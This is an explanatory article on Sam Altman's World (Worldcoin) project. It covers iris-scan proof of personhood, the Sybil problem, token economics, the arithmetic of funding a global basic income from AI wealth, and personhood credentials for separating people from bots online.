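# Sam Altman's case for Worldcoin: AI, universal basic income and proof of personhood

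## What Worldcoin is and how it was first presented

World, called Worldcoin until October 2024, is a project that gives people a digital credential in return for a photograph of their irises, along with a cryptocurrency token, WLD, where the law allows it. The credential, World ID, shows that its holder is a human being who has enrolled only once. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, founded the project in 2019 with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania. According to Fortune (2025), it had scanned about 12 million people by its United States launch in the spring of 2025. Blania hopes to reach billions.

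Altman and Blania have justified the project in several ways. Their earliest public case, from 2021, was mostly about giving a new currency to everyone on Earth. They needed the eye scan to stop people from collecting it twice.

### Founders, organisations and dates

Altman told Bloomberg in June 2021 that he had the idea for Worldcoin in late 2019, the year he left Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he had run since 2014. Novendstern had worked at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and at Wave, a money-transfer start-up. Blania, a theoretical physics student, joined after Novendstern emailed him and went on to run the company. Altman was the first investor, but in 2021 he described himself as an occasional adviser with no role in day-to-day operations.

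Two organisations now share the work. Tools for Humanity, a for-profit company with Altman as chairman and Blania as chief executive, develops the technology and operates the project's phone app. The Worldcoin Foundation, a non-profit dating from 2022, is the project's steward, and one of its subsidiaries, World Assets Ltd., minted the WLD tokens, as The Paypers reported. The two organisations overlap. Schwartz (2023), in *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization*, found that two of the foundation's three directors had been early employees of Tools for Humanity, which was also still the only manufacturer of the scanning device. Blania said he planned to let other manufacturers make the device and to pass decisions to a "decentralized autonomous organization", a body that participants govern collectively, but he gave no timetable.

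The public learned of Worldcoin before its founders planned to present it. Altman and Blania agreed to talk only after reporters had uncovered details of the project, and Bloomberg Law ran the story, *Altman Wants to Scan Your Eyeball in Exchange for Cryptocurrency* (2021), on 29 June 2021. The official unveiling followed on 21 October 2021, with news of a $25 million investment at a $1 billion valuation. After a long trial period, the founders opened the network on 24 July 2023. Their launch letter (Worldcoin, 2023) offered the token only "where laws allow", which at the time excluded the United States. The project changed its name to World in October 2024. Altman and Blania announced the full American launch on stage in San Francisco on 30 April 2025, and from 1 May people in most of the country could claim the token too.

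### Proof of personhood and the Sybil attack

Giving something away online, one portion per person, has long been difficult because one person can open many accounts. Suppose a hundred villagers are to split 1,000 tokens equally, one share per account, so that each should receive ten. If one of them, Ana, opens ten accounts with ten email addresses, there are 109 accounts in total. Ana gets nearly 92 tokens, and everyone else gets about 9.2. A program that opened 9,900 accounts alongside a hundred honest ones would take 990 of the 1,000 tokens.

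Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one person or program poses as many users to collect more than one share or vote. The defence is proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account of that kind, ideally without revealing who that person is. Showing that each account belongs to a human is not enough, because one person could open ten accounts.

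That is why a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks a visitor to pick out traffic lights, does not solve the problem. It can keep out a simple bot, but Ana can solve ten puzzles in a row. *How the Launch Works*, Worldcoin's technical paper of October 2021, covers the other options. Requiring government identity documents would exclude an estimated 1.1 billion people who have none. Schemes in which existing members vouch for new ones, sometimes with a deposit at stake, are hard to scale. Worldcoin settled on biometrics, and chose the iris over the face because it judged that a face holds too little information to tell billions of people apart.

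### How a person enrols

The scanning device is called the Orb. The 2021 version was a mirrored sphere 20 centimetres across that weighed about 2.5 kilograms. The cryptography behind the system comes from the 2021 paper. A reporter went through the scanning process in 2025 for TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*.

A newcomer first downloads World App. In the 2021 design, the app generates two linked cryptographic keys, a private one that stays on the phone and a public one that the system can register. The phone displays a scrambled form of the public key as a QR code. The newcomer holds the code up to the Orb, then looks into its camera.

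A neural network now combines readings from several sensors, including an infrared camera and a thermometer, to check that a living person is present. This check was designed to catch attackers who show the device a photograph, a patterned contact lens or an animal's eye. Meanwhile, a telephoto lens takes close-up pictures of the irises, and software turns them into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros in the 2025 version.

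The system then compares each newcomer with everyone who enrolled before. This is harder than unlocking a phone with a face, where the phone compares its owner with a single stored record. Each newcomer has to differ from every earlier entry, and the chance of an accidental match rises as the database grows. In 2021 Worldcoin set a target of one false match in a million comparisons per eye, or one in a trillion for both eyes together, assuming that errors in the two eyes are independent. On the way to a billion users, the average newcomer would be compared with about half a billion earlier codes. At one in a trillion per comparison, the chance of a false match is 0.05 per cent, which is the company's own estimate of the share of legitimate people the system would turn away, or half a million out of a billion.

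The opposite error would let Ana register again. Worldcoin aimed to miss only one repeat registration in 7,000, so she would need on average about 7,000 visits to an Orb to get a second account. These figures were all design goals. The company published them when it had about 130,000 users, too few to test how the system would perform with a billion.

If the search finds no match, the newcomer receives a World ID and, where the law permits, a grant of WLD. TIME's reporter waited about a minute and received tokens worth roughly $42. The Orb then encrypts several codes derived from the iris code, sends each to a different server for use in future comparisons, and deletes its own copy of the data. European regulators and the company disagree about whether the remaining data is still personal.

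After enrolment, using the World ID depends on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The app proves to a website, roughly, that "I hold the private key to one of the public keys on the register". The website can confirm that the user is enrolled, but not which enrolled person they are. In the 2021 design, the same method separated the eye scan from the payment. The app created a wallet address, proved that its owner was on the register, and sent a "nullifier", a marker that would be the same if that person tried to claim again. The system could therefore refuse a second payment without identifying the person claiming it.

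### The 2021 case: a currency for everyone

According to FF News, the project described itself in October 2021 as "a new, collectively owned global currency". *How the Launch Works* begins with a coordination problem. A currency becomes more useful as more people hold it, but few people want one that hardly anybody else holds. The company thought this was largely why cryptocurrency had reached only about 3 per cent of the world's population. Its answer was to give most of the new currency away to as many different people as possible.

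Bitcoin gives its new coins to "miners", the operators whose computers keep the network secure. Worldcoin planned to run on top of Ethereum, an established blockchain that already had its own security, so it could use its new coins to recruit users instead.

In this argument, the need for an iris scan follows from the giveaway. Blania told Bloomberg in June that scanning was essential because it would stop people from registering several times to defraud the system. In October he told Browne (2021), in *Would you get an eye scan in exchange for free cryptocurrency?*, "The only solution for that problem, we found, was to build an orb." The 2021 paper also described secondary uses. Outside developers would one day be able to check that their own users were unique people, and the company wrote that its invention could "unlock much more" than a currency. The paper discussed bots mainly as something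 that might try to collect a human's share.

#### Basic income and access to finance

Altman explained Worldcoin to Bloomberg in June 2021 by saying that he had been interested in universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, and in "what's going to happen to global wealth redistribution". He then asked, "Is there a way we can use technology to do that at global scale?" Two years earlier, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he had discussed how a system able to pay everyone might make government redistribution unnecessary.

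In the same Bloomberg report, Blania said, "So many people around the world don't have access to financial systems ..." and he thought cryptocurrency could provide it. By October he was treating basic income as one possible use among others. He told Browne he was "very excited about UBI over the long term" but thought it very hard to implement at that moment, and he put it alongside the big financial companies that others might build on the network. *How the Launch Works*, which lists both men among its authors, makes its case without mentioning basic income.

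Worldcoin offered each person a single grant, which fell some way short of a basic income. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin, Now Valued at $1B, Has Grand Plans* (2021) put the grant's value at between $10 and $200 per person, with a tenth available immediately and the rest over two years. The plan included no further payments after that, and the founders only later took up the question of how to fund a true basic income.

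#### Paying people to join

The grant makes more sense as a recruitment bonus. According to TIME, Altman took the idea from PayPal, which his mentor Peter Thiel co-founded. PayPal spent less than $10 million of its early funding on building its product and around $70 million on a referral scheme that paid $10 to each new user and $10 to whoever had invited them. TIME's account dates from 2025, and *How the Launch Works* does not mention PayPal, but it describes much the same mechanism. New users receive coins for joining, the people who sign them up receive coins for each enrolment, and both amounts shrink over time, so those who come early receive more.

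One large difference is that PayPal paid in dollars, which kept their value whether or not PayPal succeeded, while Worldcoin promised to pay in its own token. Paying this way costs the company nothing, as TIME pointed out, but it moves the risk to the recruits, whose reward is worth something only if other people keep wanting the token. During the first trials the token did not exist yet, and the company gave volunteers mostly Bitcoin.

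The scheme is also hard to reconcile with the promise of a fair share for everyone. Blania told CoinDesk that 8 billion of the 10 billion tokens would go to the public and 2 billion to investors and a future foundation. The public portion comes to about one token for each of the nearly 8 billion people then alive. For that token to be worth $10, the low end of the advertised range, the public portion would have had to be worth about $80 billion. In 2025 TIME valued all the tokens, most of them not yet in circulation, at around $12 billion and gave the public's portion as 75 per cent, which works out at a little over a dollar per person. Early recruits could receive much more than that only because most people had not signed up. Worldcoin also planned to hold back Orbs from countries where the law was unclear, so some people would join late and receive less through no choice of their own.

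"Collectively owned" likewise referred to who would hold the coins and left open who would make the decisions. In October 2021 the company said it was still in the early stages of designing a system of governance. The foundation did not yet exist.

#### The field tests

Worldcoin's best evidence in 2021 was that people were willing to line up to enrol. It had placed about 30 prototype Orbs with 25 independent operators in 12 countries, and in the four weeks before the unveiling the operators enrolled an average of 764 people a week per Orb. An operator in Indonesia signed up more than 30,000 people in a little over four months, partly by working with a food delivery company to enrol its drivers. People in Sudan sometimes waited three hours to enrol.

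These figures show that many people will enrol for free money. They are little evidence of whether anyone wanted the currency for its own sake, since there was not yet a currency to use. The payments also gave operators a reason to enrol people quickly, and the company intended to strengthen this incentive by making operators bid against one another for the right to run an Orb. When TIME's reporter asked a student in a Seoul coffee shop in 2025 why he had enrolled, he said, "I just came for the money." He had accepted the privacy terms without reading them.

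The company used its field tests to chart how enrolment might grow as factories produced some 4,000 Orbs a month. It labelled the chart a thought experiment and "by no means a prediction". Altman and Blania wrote in their announcement that "the outcome is uncertain", as quoted in Product Hunt's *Universal basic crypto*. But VentureBeat reported that more than a billion people would join within two years at the current trajectory. By the spring of 2025, three and a half years later, the project had reached a little over 1 per cent of that number.

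## The proposal to share AI wealth through a basic income

Basic income was a minor part of Worldcoin's plans in 2021. By the time the network opened in July 2023, ChatGPT had been out for eight months and Altman was linking the project to AI's possible effects on the economy. He told Reuters that AI would have "massive economic implications" and that a basic income could help combat inequality. World ID might also reduce fraud in basic income payments.

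Pieced together from what Altman and Blania have said over the years, the argument runs:

1. AI will take over much of the work that people do today.
2. Without new policy, most of the resulting wealth will go to the few who own AI companies and other capital.
3. Everyone should get a share of that wealth.
4. No existing system can pay every person on Earth once and only once.
5. World could become such a system.

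The five premises don't include a source of funding. Altman once proposed one, but only for the United States.

### Altman's plan for American wealth

Seven months before Worldcoin's unveiling, Altman (2021) argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* that as software does more of the work, the price of many kinds of labour will fall toward zero and power will shift from workers to owners. He expected taxing income to work badly then, because many of the remaining jobs would create little economic value. He wanted the government to tax companies and land instead.

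He called his scheme the American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly portion of both. He preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them offshore, while everyone who owns a share wants its price to rise.

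Altman estimated that after ten years the fund would pay each adult about $13,500 a year. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade, to a total of $160 trillion, and that the tax would reduce their value by 15 per cent, to $136 trillion. A 2.5 per cent tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, with about $8,500 paid in shares and $5,100 in cash. He acknowledged that land values had historically risen more slowly than he assumed. He also worried that companies would return money to shareholders instead of investing it.

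This is a national scheme, and the country has a government that can levy the tax. If the same $3.4 trillion went to all 8.2 billion people in the world, each would get about $415 a year, or $35 a month, and American voters would have to agree to send about 96 per cent of the money abroad. Altman argued that sharing is fair, keeps society stable and produces more growth. Stability and growth are reasons for a country to share with its own citizens. Only fairness is clearly a reason to share with people in other countries, and the essay does not extend the argument to them.

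The forecasts about work and wealth are uncertain, and Altman hedges them. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he is "not a long-term jobs doomer", and he expects people to invent new roles, though he has warned about the near term. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* summarises a July 2025 conversation with the podcaster Theo Von in which Altman described two possible economies. In one, powerful AI is free and makes everyone much more productive and wealthy. In the other, its value goes to its owners and society has to find a new way to distribute wealth. The case for an AI-funded basic income is much stronger in the second.

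OpenAI has conceded that this second outcome could happen, warning in its 2026 policy paper that the gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI" (quoted by The Decoder). Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote in an essay that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently drives down the demand for labour, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance it (excerpted in Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*).

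### Delivering an income and funding one

At OpenAI's last in-person forum of 2023, Blania called basic income "a big part of why Sam started the company" and described Worldcoin as infrastructure that could distribute one independently of governments. A fintech policy adviser at the Federal Reserve then said she could see many uses for the identity system, but not how it would lead to a basic income.

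Blania answered that a company like OpenAI could decide to share a percentage of its revenue with Worldcoin's users. "So we are not solving UBI in any way or shape," he said. The money would have to come from elsewhere, and Worldcoin would distribute it. He also agreed with a questioner who suggested that the project's own small payments would eventually run out, and that large ones would require AI to raise productivity.

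That answer leaves the harder part of the problem, funding the income, to somebody else. Paying $1,000 a month to 8.2 billion people would cost about $98 trillion a year, which is not far short of the world's annual economic output. If an AI company gave away $10 billion, each person would get $1.22. OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its funding round in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Selling the company at that price and sharing out the proceeds would give each person a single payment of about $104.

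A smaller payment would still matter to very poor people. Giving everyone in the world a dollar a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, somewhat less than Altman projected his American tax would raise. That is a large sum, but governments already deal with amounts of that size.

Altman also expects AI to lower prices, so that the same payment would buy more. In his 2021 essay, he invited readers to imagine the price of everything halving every two years for decades. After ten years of this, goods that now cost $1,000 would cost about $31, and buying them every month for everyone on Earth would take $3.1 trillion a year instead of $98 trillion. This is the best answer to the problem of cost, but it depends on an extraordinary fall in prices, including the price of housing. Altman predicted in the same essay that land would become more valuable because its supply is fixed. Falling prices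 could also shrink the revenue available for sharing. Altman has himself predicted that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", Fortune reported.

Even a rich AI company would have no obligation to pay. Blania said only that one "could decide" to. Altman told Reuters in 2023 that he had no clear idea which entity would hand out the money and that a world with basic income was "very far in the future". He argued for starting anyway because people needed to experiment to find out what to do. That is a fair defence of a pilot project, but it gives a person who enrols today no claim on any future income.

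### What the token can pay

Worldcoin had its own token to give away. Its 2023 white paper set aside 75 per cent of the tokens for the public (Fortune, 2023), down from the 80 per cent planned in 2021. Split equally among everyone now alive, that would be about nine-tenths of a token each.

New users at launch could claim 25 WLD, according to CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023). That is about 27 times an equal share. The grant's value depended heavily on when its owner sold it. WLD traded at around $2.76 on launch day, after reaching $3.31. It peaked at $11.82 in March 2024 and had fallen to about $0.25 by April 2026, according to Coinlive.

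| Date | Price of one WLD | 25 WLD launch grant | Equal share for everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (launch day) | $2.76 | $69.00 | $2.52 |
| March 2024 (peak) | $11.82 | $295.50 | $10.81 |
| April 2026 | $0.25 | $6.25 | $0.23 |

The last column overstates the token's value because it is calculated as if billions of people could sell at the market price without pushing it down. At launch, no more than 143 million tokens could circulate, about 1.4 per cent of the total supply. Of these, 100 million went to market makers, trading firms that stand ready to buy and sell so that others can trade easily, and 43 million went to users who had already enrolled.

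Blockworks' *World's killer consumer app might be UBI* says World's later practice of paying verified users small, regular sums in WLD over a year has "the bones" of a basic income. But someone who relies on a monthly income to buy food needs to know roughly what next month's payment will buy, and WLD lost about 98 per cent of its value in two years.

The white paper left open one way to keep paying people after the original tokens have gone. The cap of 10 billion tokens lasts until 2038, after which those who govern the network may create new ones at up to 1.5 per cent a year and decide who receives them. Even if the public received all 150 million tokens this would allow in the first year, each of 8.2 billion people would get less than a fiftieth of a token, worth under half a cent at the April 2026 price and about 22 cents at the peak. To provide everyone with $1,000 a month, each new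 token would have to sell for around $656,000. Creating tokens also transfers value from existing holders of WLD to whoever receives the new tokens, rather than creating wealth, so it can redistribute AI profits only if those profits have first gone into WLD.

### The American cash trial

Better evidence exists on how a basic income affects the people who receive it. Altman told the All-In podcast that he began thinking in 2016 about what advanced AI would do to jobs, and he helped fund a large trial of cash payments by the research organisation OpenResearch. The trial cost $60 million, ran for three years and enrolled about 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois, according to Blockworks. Participants received between $50 and $1,000 a month, TechSpot reported, and those who received $50 were the comparison group.

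In the first year the researchers found "significant reductions in stress, mental distress, and food insecurity", but those effects faded in the second and third years. They concluded that even $1,000 a month could not solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of living.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a modest cheque will settle the social effects of AI, although the same $1,000 would go much further in a poor country. The trial also has limits that careful measurement could not remove. Payments to a few thousand people in two large states cannot affect rents, wages or prices, whereas payments to everyone might. Participants knew the money would stop, nobody had to raise taxes to provide it, and most people around them still had jobs. The researchers therefore could not observe what a basic income does in an economy where AI has replaced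 much of the workforce.

The trial had little bearing on the case for Worldcoin in particular. OpenResearch paid people it had chosen and could identify, so it did not need an Orb, and its participants did not bear the risk of a volatile token.

### From income to compute and ownership

By 2024 Altman was already considering a replacement for cash. On the All-In podcast he proposed "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the processing capacity that AI models run on. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quoted him as saying, "Everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute." People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Altman liked the idea that each person would own part of what AI produces, and he thought a slice might become more valuable than money.

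Tenants cannot pay rent in compute, though, so many recipients would have to sell their slice immediately. For them the scheme would be a cash income that varies with the market price of computing. That price could well fall, since Altman also expects companies to sell abundant, cheap intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects on political grounds that such credits would make people dependent on private companies where they should have rights as citizens. The strength of this objection may depend on what people hold, because a company can change the terms of a credit for its own service much more easily than it can take back shares that someone owns.

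Altman has since moved toward giving people ownership shares. "I used to be really excited about things like UBI," he told Theo Von in July 2025 (quoted in Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). He now wanted people to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", which he called universal basic wealth, though he said he did not like the word "basic" either. In 2026 he said that a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need" and proposed collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted in Weeks). Knight reports that he similarly told The Atlantic that May that fixed cash payments were insufficient on their own.

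Altman presents this as a change of mind, which is true of his view on cash. But the American Equity Fund he proposed in a 2021 essay would already have paid out more in shares than in dollars. His current view is closer to that proposal than to the monthly payments people usually mean by basic income.

OpenAI adopted the ownership idea in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), whose proposals include a Public Wealth Fund. Every citizen would have a stake in the fund, including people with no investments. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* explains the reasoning: if machines produce more of the value and workers less, wealth will go to those who "own the robots", so more people need to own them.

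In July 2026 OpenAI was in talks about giving the United States government 5 per cent of the company, which Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described as "very preliminary". According to Tom's Hardware, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same proportion into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, or $170 for each American adult, using Altman's figure of 250 million adults. A fund that kept the shares and paid out only the returns would give each adult a few dollars a year. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a 50 per cent public stake in the leading companies, with voting rights and board seats, the Free Press Journal reported.

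In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that will start with 5 per cent of its shares if stockholders approve. Elon Musk has also announced a gift of SpaceX shares for American children. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) found that the two together were worth roughly two days of the country's wages.

These offers weaken the objection that AI companies will never share anything, but they give less support to the case for World. Axios reported that OpenAI's shares might reach the public through "Trump accounts", the government's savings accounts for children, or some other vehicle. So Altman's most concrete plan for sharing AI wealth would rely on a national government, which can already tell its own citizens apart.

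### Whether the payments need World

Blania has three reasons for not leaving proof of personhood to governments. He told the OpenAI audience that about 45 per cent of the world's population has no digital identity suitable for the purpose. He said that large government systems were already failing against unsophisticated deepfakes. He also thought that governments might attack proof of personhood if it became important enough. An audience member who liked basic income but found the Orb frightening asked whether the two had to go together, and Blania replied, "Unfortunately, I think yes."

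Blania's own example of Aadhaar, India's national identity system, counts against that answer. He called it a very good centralised analogy to Worldcoin, and one of Aadhaar's founding technologists had joined Worldcoin. India has shown that a state can enrol a vast population with biometrics and check for duplicates. Governments already pay pensions and benefits, with some fraud, and a country that raises taxes for a basic income could use the same channels.

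World would have an advantage where a payment has to cross borders, or where people have no identity documents or live under a government that cannot or will not pay them. Even there, it would not be fully independent of governments, since a state that objected to a global income could keep Orbs out.

The system also has to reach people. At the end of 2023 Worldcoin had 2.3 million verified users and about 300 active Orbs, and Blania hoped to have 50,000. He expected that by the following year "a couple million" people might be joining every week. At two million a week, enrolling today's world population would take 79 years. If 50,000 Orbs each matched the average of 764 people a week from the 2021 field tests, it would take about four years. But those tests took place where operators could find plenty of willing people, and the last billion would be much harder to reach than the first. People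 without smartphones, who are often those who most need the money, would also need another way to hold the credential and receive payments.

Blania did not dispute that distribution would be "really, really tough". He suggested letting trusted humans give a limited number of World IDs to the few people whose irises the Orb cannot read. Blockworks reported that World has also begun paying some tokens to users who verify themselves with a government document instead of an iris scan. This helps people who live far from an Orb only if they have such a document, which their own government could also use to pay them.

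## The proposal to tell people from bots with a global identity

The other main argument for World is that websites will need another way of knowing how many people they are dealing with, because AI programs can increasingly run online accounts that look just like people's. This argument does not depend on anyone funding a basic income. Blania told the OpenAI audience in late 2023 that he expected Worldcoin to be used first as a "decentralized human gate" for online services, and later for public control of AI systems and basic income.

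### Why websites might want a credential

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Personhood credentials*. Both lead authors had ties to OpenAI, but the paper does not endorse World's design or any other. It begins by observing that AI accounts are becoming harder to recognise, because AI can now write in a personal voice, appear on video and browse a site like an ordinary visitor. They are also becoming cheaper. Deceptive campaigns used to need people to write the posts, which limited their size and quality.

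Evidence for this predates the current generation of AI. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (Jain, Vance-Law et al., 2023) describes a 2020 experiment in which two researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators. AI wrote half of the emails and students wrote the rest, and the AI emails drew only 2 per cent fewer responses. In 2025, according to TIME, University of Zurich researchers found that AI comments on a Reddit forum were up to six times more successful than human ones at changing readers' minds.

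CAPTCHAs and other behavioural tests work only while programs behave differently from people. Jain and colleagues note that in 2023 bots already tended to solve CAPTCHAs faster than humans. The problem will get worse because any improvement that helps an AI agent book a flight on a website will probably help it pass the website's tests too.

Adler and colleagues therefore want a credential that relies on two things AI could not do when they wrote: appear in person and forge strong cryptography. An issuer would give each person at most one. Every website would see a different pseudonym for the same holder, so neither the websites nor the issuer could link that person's activities. A forum could then allow one account per credential, and anyone it banned could not return under a new name.

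Much of the benefit comes from the cap. If a site allows 20 posts a day per credential, someone who wants to publish a million posts a day needs 50,000 people's credentials, where 50,000 email addresses would have been enough before. Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, expected that most people who had never heard of such systems would scan their eyes on someone else's behalf for $30. At that price, the 50,000 credentials would cost $1.5 million up front, which would deter most spammers but perhaps not a government trying to swing an election.

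### Government documents and social graphs

Blania did not want to rely on government identity systems, which leave out many people and expose the credential to attack by hostile states. The project's white paper, reproduced in WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale*, also describes a more technical problem. Ana, the villager with ten accounts, may have a passport and a driving licence with different numbers and addresses. A global system would have to work out that both belong to her, and do so again whenever she renews one. The white paper says privacy is easier to protect, since a phone can read the chip in a modern passport and submit a scrambled value without her name. But relatively few people have documents with chips.

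The worry about hostile states also applies to iris scans. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, points out that a government could make its citizens look into an Orb while holding up the government's own QR code, to gain control of millions of World IDs. It would still need a real person for every ID, whereas it could issue passports to people who don't exist.

The main alternative to documents and biometrics is a social graph, a network in which existing members vouch for newcomers. Blania said his team had built versions of all three approaches. He had also met teams at large social networks who had tried social graphs for years, and he concluded that such systems break once money is involved. AI would make this worse, because agents could build up reputations "very rapidly". This argument is persuasive for a network that counts online friendships and messages, but much less so for one that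 requires people to meet, as in a scheme Buterin mentions where four randomly chosen locals register each newcomer together.

Buterin rated the approaches as follows. "Ordinary devices" means systems such as Proof of Humanity, which asks newcomers to upload a video of themselves.

| Approach | Privacy | Accessibility | Decentralisation | Resistance to fake people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social graph | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High in a well-run system |
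| Biometrics on ordinary devices | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics on special hardware, such as the Orb | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

He recommended combining biometric IDs with a social graph. A social graph that starts with a few hundred friends of the founders will miss whole regions of the world, but one that starts with tens of millions of biometric ID holders might work. Blania told the OpenAI audience that he agreed in principle and had people working on it, though he was more pessimistic about what AI would do to the social graph.

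World has since become less strict about documents. By April 2026 it offered three levels of assurance: a selfie at the bottom, an official ID in the middle and "Human" at the top (Biometric Update, *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*). Some people may prefer official involvement. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people about such systems for *Personhood Credentials*, and participants' suggestions included government supervision of credential issuers. That is the opposite of what Blania wants, though the sample is too small to show how common the view is.

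### Why the Orb photographs irises

Enrolment compares each newcomer with all *N* people already on the register. If *f* is the false-match rate, the chance that two different people's codes match in a single comparison, the newcomer should expect *N × f* false matches. With all 8.2 billion people enrolled, the figures are:

| False-match rate | Expected false matches for one more newcomer | Expected false matches among all pairs of people |
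|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,200 | 34 trillion |
| One in a billion | 8.2 | 34 billion |
| One in a trillion | 0.0082 | 34 million |

With a false match rate of one in a billion, the system would wrongly reject nearly all of the last people to join. At one in a trillion, Worldcoin's 2021 target for both eyes together, it would wrongly reject about 0.8 per cent of them, and about 33 million people in total.

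Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, whereas searching a whole register takes one for each person already enrolled, so doubling the register doubles the work for each newcomer. The work of enrolling everyone grows with the square of the population, because *N* people form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and doubling the population roughly quadruples the total. Blania called the step from unlocking a phone to searching a register "an exponential explosion in complexity". The increase is large, but exponential growth would mean that each additional person multiplied the work by a fixed factor, which would make a register of billions impossible.

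The number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size, so even a low error rate can produce false matches in a small group. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, Daugman compares the problem with the puzzle of how many people must be in a room before two probably share a birthday. He takes one false match per thousand comparisons as a good benchmark for face recognition. At that rate, a false match is more likely than not in a group of only 38 people, who form 703 pairs. The white paper estimates that a global system using faces would reject "over ten percent" of legitimate newcomers. At 8.2 billion people, that implies a much lower error rate of one false match in about 80 billion comparisons.

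Irises have much more random variation. Daugman, who developed the standard method of encoding them, estimates that a typical code contains about 245 bits of independent information, the same as 245 coin tosses. Two codes from the same eye never agree perfectly, so the operator must choose how much disagreement to tolerate. Lowering this tolerance by one percentage point reduces false matches almost tenfold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested this with 1.2 trillion comparisons and found rates close to Daugman's predictions. At a tolerance of 29 per cent, Daugman estimates a false-match rate of around one in 10 billion for one eye and, because a person's two irises are almost independent, one in 100 billion billion for both. At that rate, even 12 billion people would probably produce no false matches.

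The two-eye figure is extrapolated and assumes good images. WorldDAO's copy of the white paper gives an early, deliberately conservative estimate of one in a million for outdoor scanning, the same as the 2021 target for a single eye. Daugman also found that the amount of information in iris codes varies by ethnic group, from about 225 to 265 bits. With one eye and a strict threshold, a register could hold 16 million people at the low end and 278 million at the high end before a false match became likely. A system with one global threshold could therefore wrongly reject people from some groups more often than others.

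### One issuer or several

Iris scans are a strong choice if the aim is to give each person on Earth exactly one credential, but controlling bots may not require that. Adler and colleagues see advantages in having several trusted issuers, some using government documents, some biometrics and some social graphs. People could choose an issuer they trusted, and no single organisation would control access to the internet. However, one person might collect a credential from each issuer.

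With five issuers, the spammer who needed 50,000 people would need 10,000 instead. That weakens the cap but leaves most of its value. But Ana could collect five basic incomes or cast five votes. So the demand for strict global uniqueness comes mainly from the plan to hand out money and votes. A website that only wants fewer bots has less reason to insist on an Orb.

### What a World ID leaves open

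A World ID shows that one person enrolled. Worldcoin's essay *Humanness in the Age of AI* argued that proof of personhood also addresses the spread of deceptive AI-generated content. Proof of personhood can limit how many accounts spread such content, but it cannot show who wrote a particular post, because a verified person can still paste in text from a chatbot.

Enrolment also doesn't show who is using the account today. In 2023, Buterin had already seen signs that people were selling World IDs by registering with a buyer's key. He suggested letting people re-register and cancel their old ID, so that buyers couldn't rely on the IDs they bought. This does little against short rentals, since someone who rents out an ID for an afternoon has no reason to cancel it.

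World's main answer is a second biometric check. The Orb sends an encoded picture of the newcomer's face to their phone, and the app can later compare it with a fresh selfie. According to a company press release in The Manila Times (2024), the whole comparison takes place on the phone. A face is accurate enough for this check because the app has only one template to match. At Daugman's benchmark, a random buyer would pass about once in a thousand tries.

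Blania admitted that attackers could get round the check with emulators, programs that imitate a phone, and thought people might have to return to an Orb about once a year. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a newer draft design for World ID that does the matching in a protected area of a cloud server. This moves the decision off a phone that a cheat may control, but the images have to leave the phone. Neither version stops someone who willingly sells their World ID from looking into the camera whenever the buyer asks.

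#### Letting agents use the credential

Many people will want bots to act for them. When the founder of an AI agent company asked Blania how that would work, he said World ID would cap the number of agents each person could deploy. World's AgentKit now does roughly this. As AlexaBlockchain explains, a World ID holder records an agent's digital wallet in a public registry called AgentBook. When the agent visits a participating website, the site can ask for payment, proof that a unique person is behind the agent, or both. If one person runs ten agents, all ten can share one allowance, such as a single free trial.

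According to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*, the company's chief product officer compared this to giving someone power of attorney, and websites can still block users who behave badly. The comparison is fair, but it shows how far the project has shifted from its original promise to tell sites whether they are dealing with a human. A site that accepts such agents learns only that one human authorised the program, and that person may not have looked at anything it did afterwards.

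### Voting, AI governance and finance

Blania wanted Worldcoin to support "global governance over AI systems" in the medium term, and he suggested working with OpenAI on democratic experiments. Buterin argues more generally that if nobody can count people online, online votes go to whoever can afford the most accounts, and services that charge a fee to keep attackers out also exclude poorer users.

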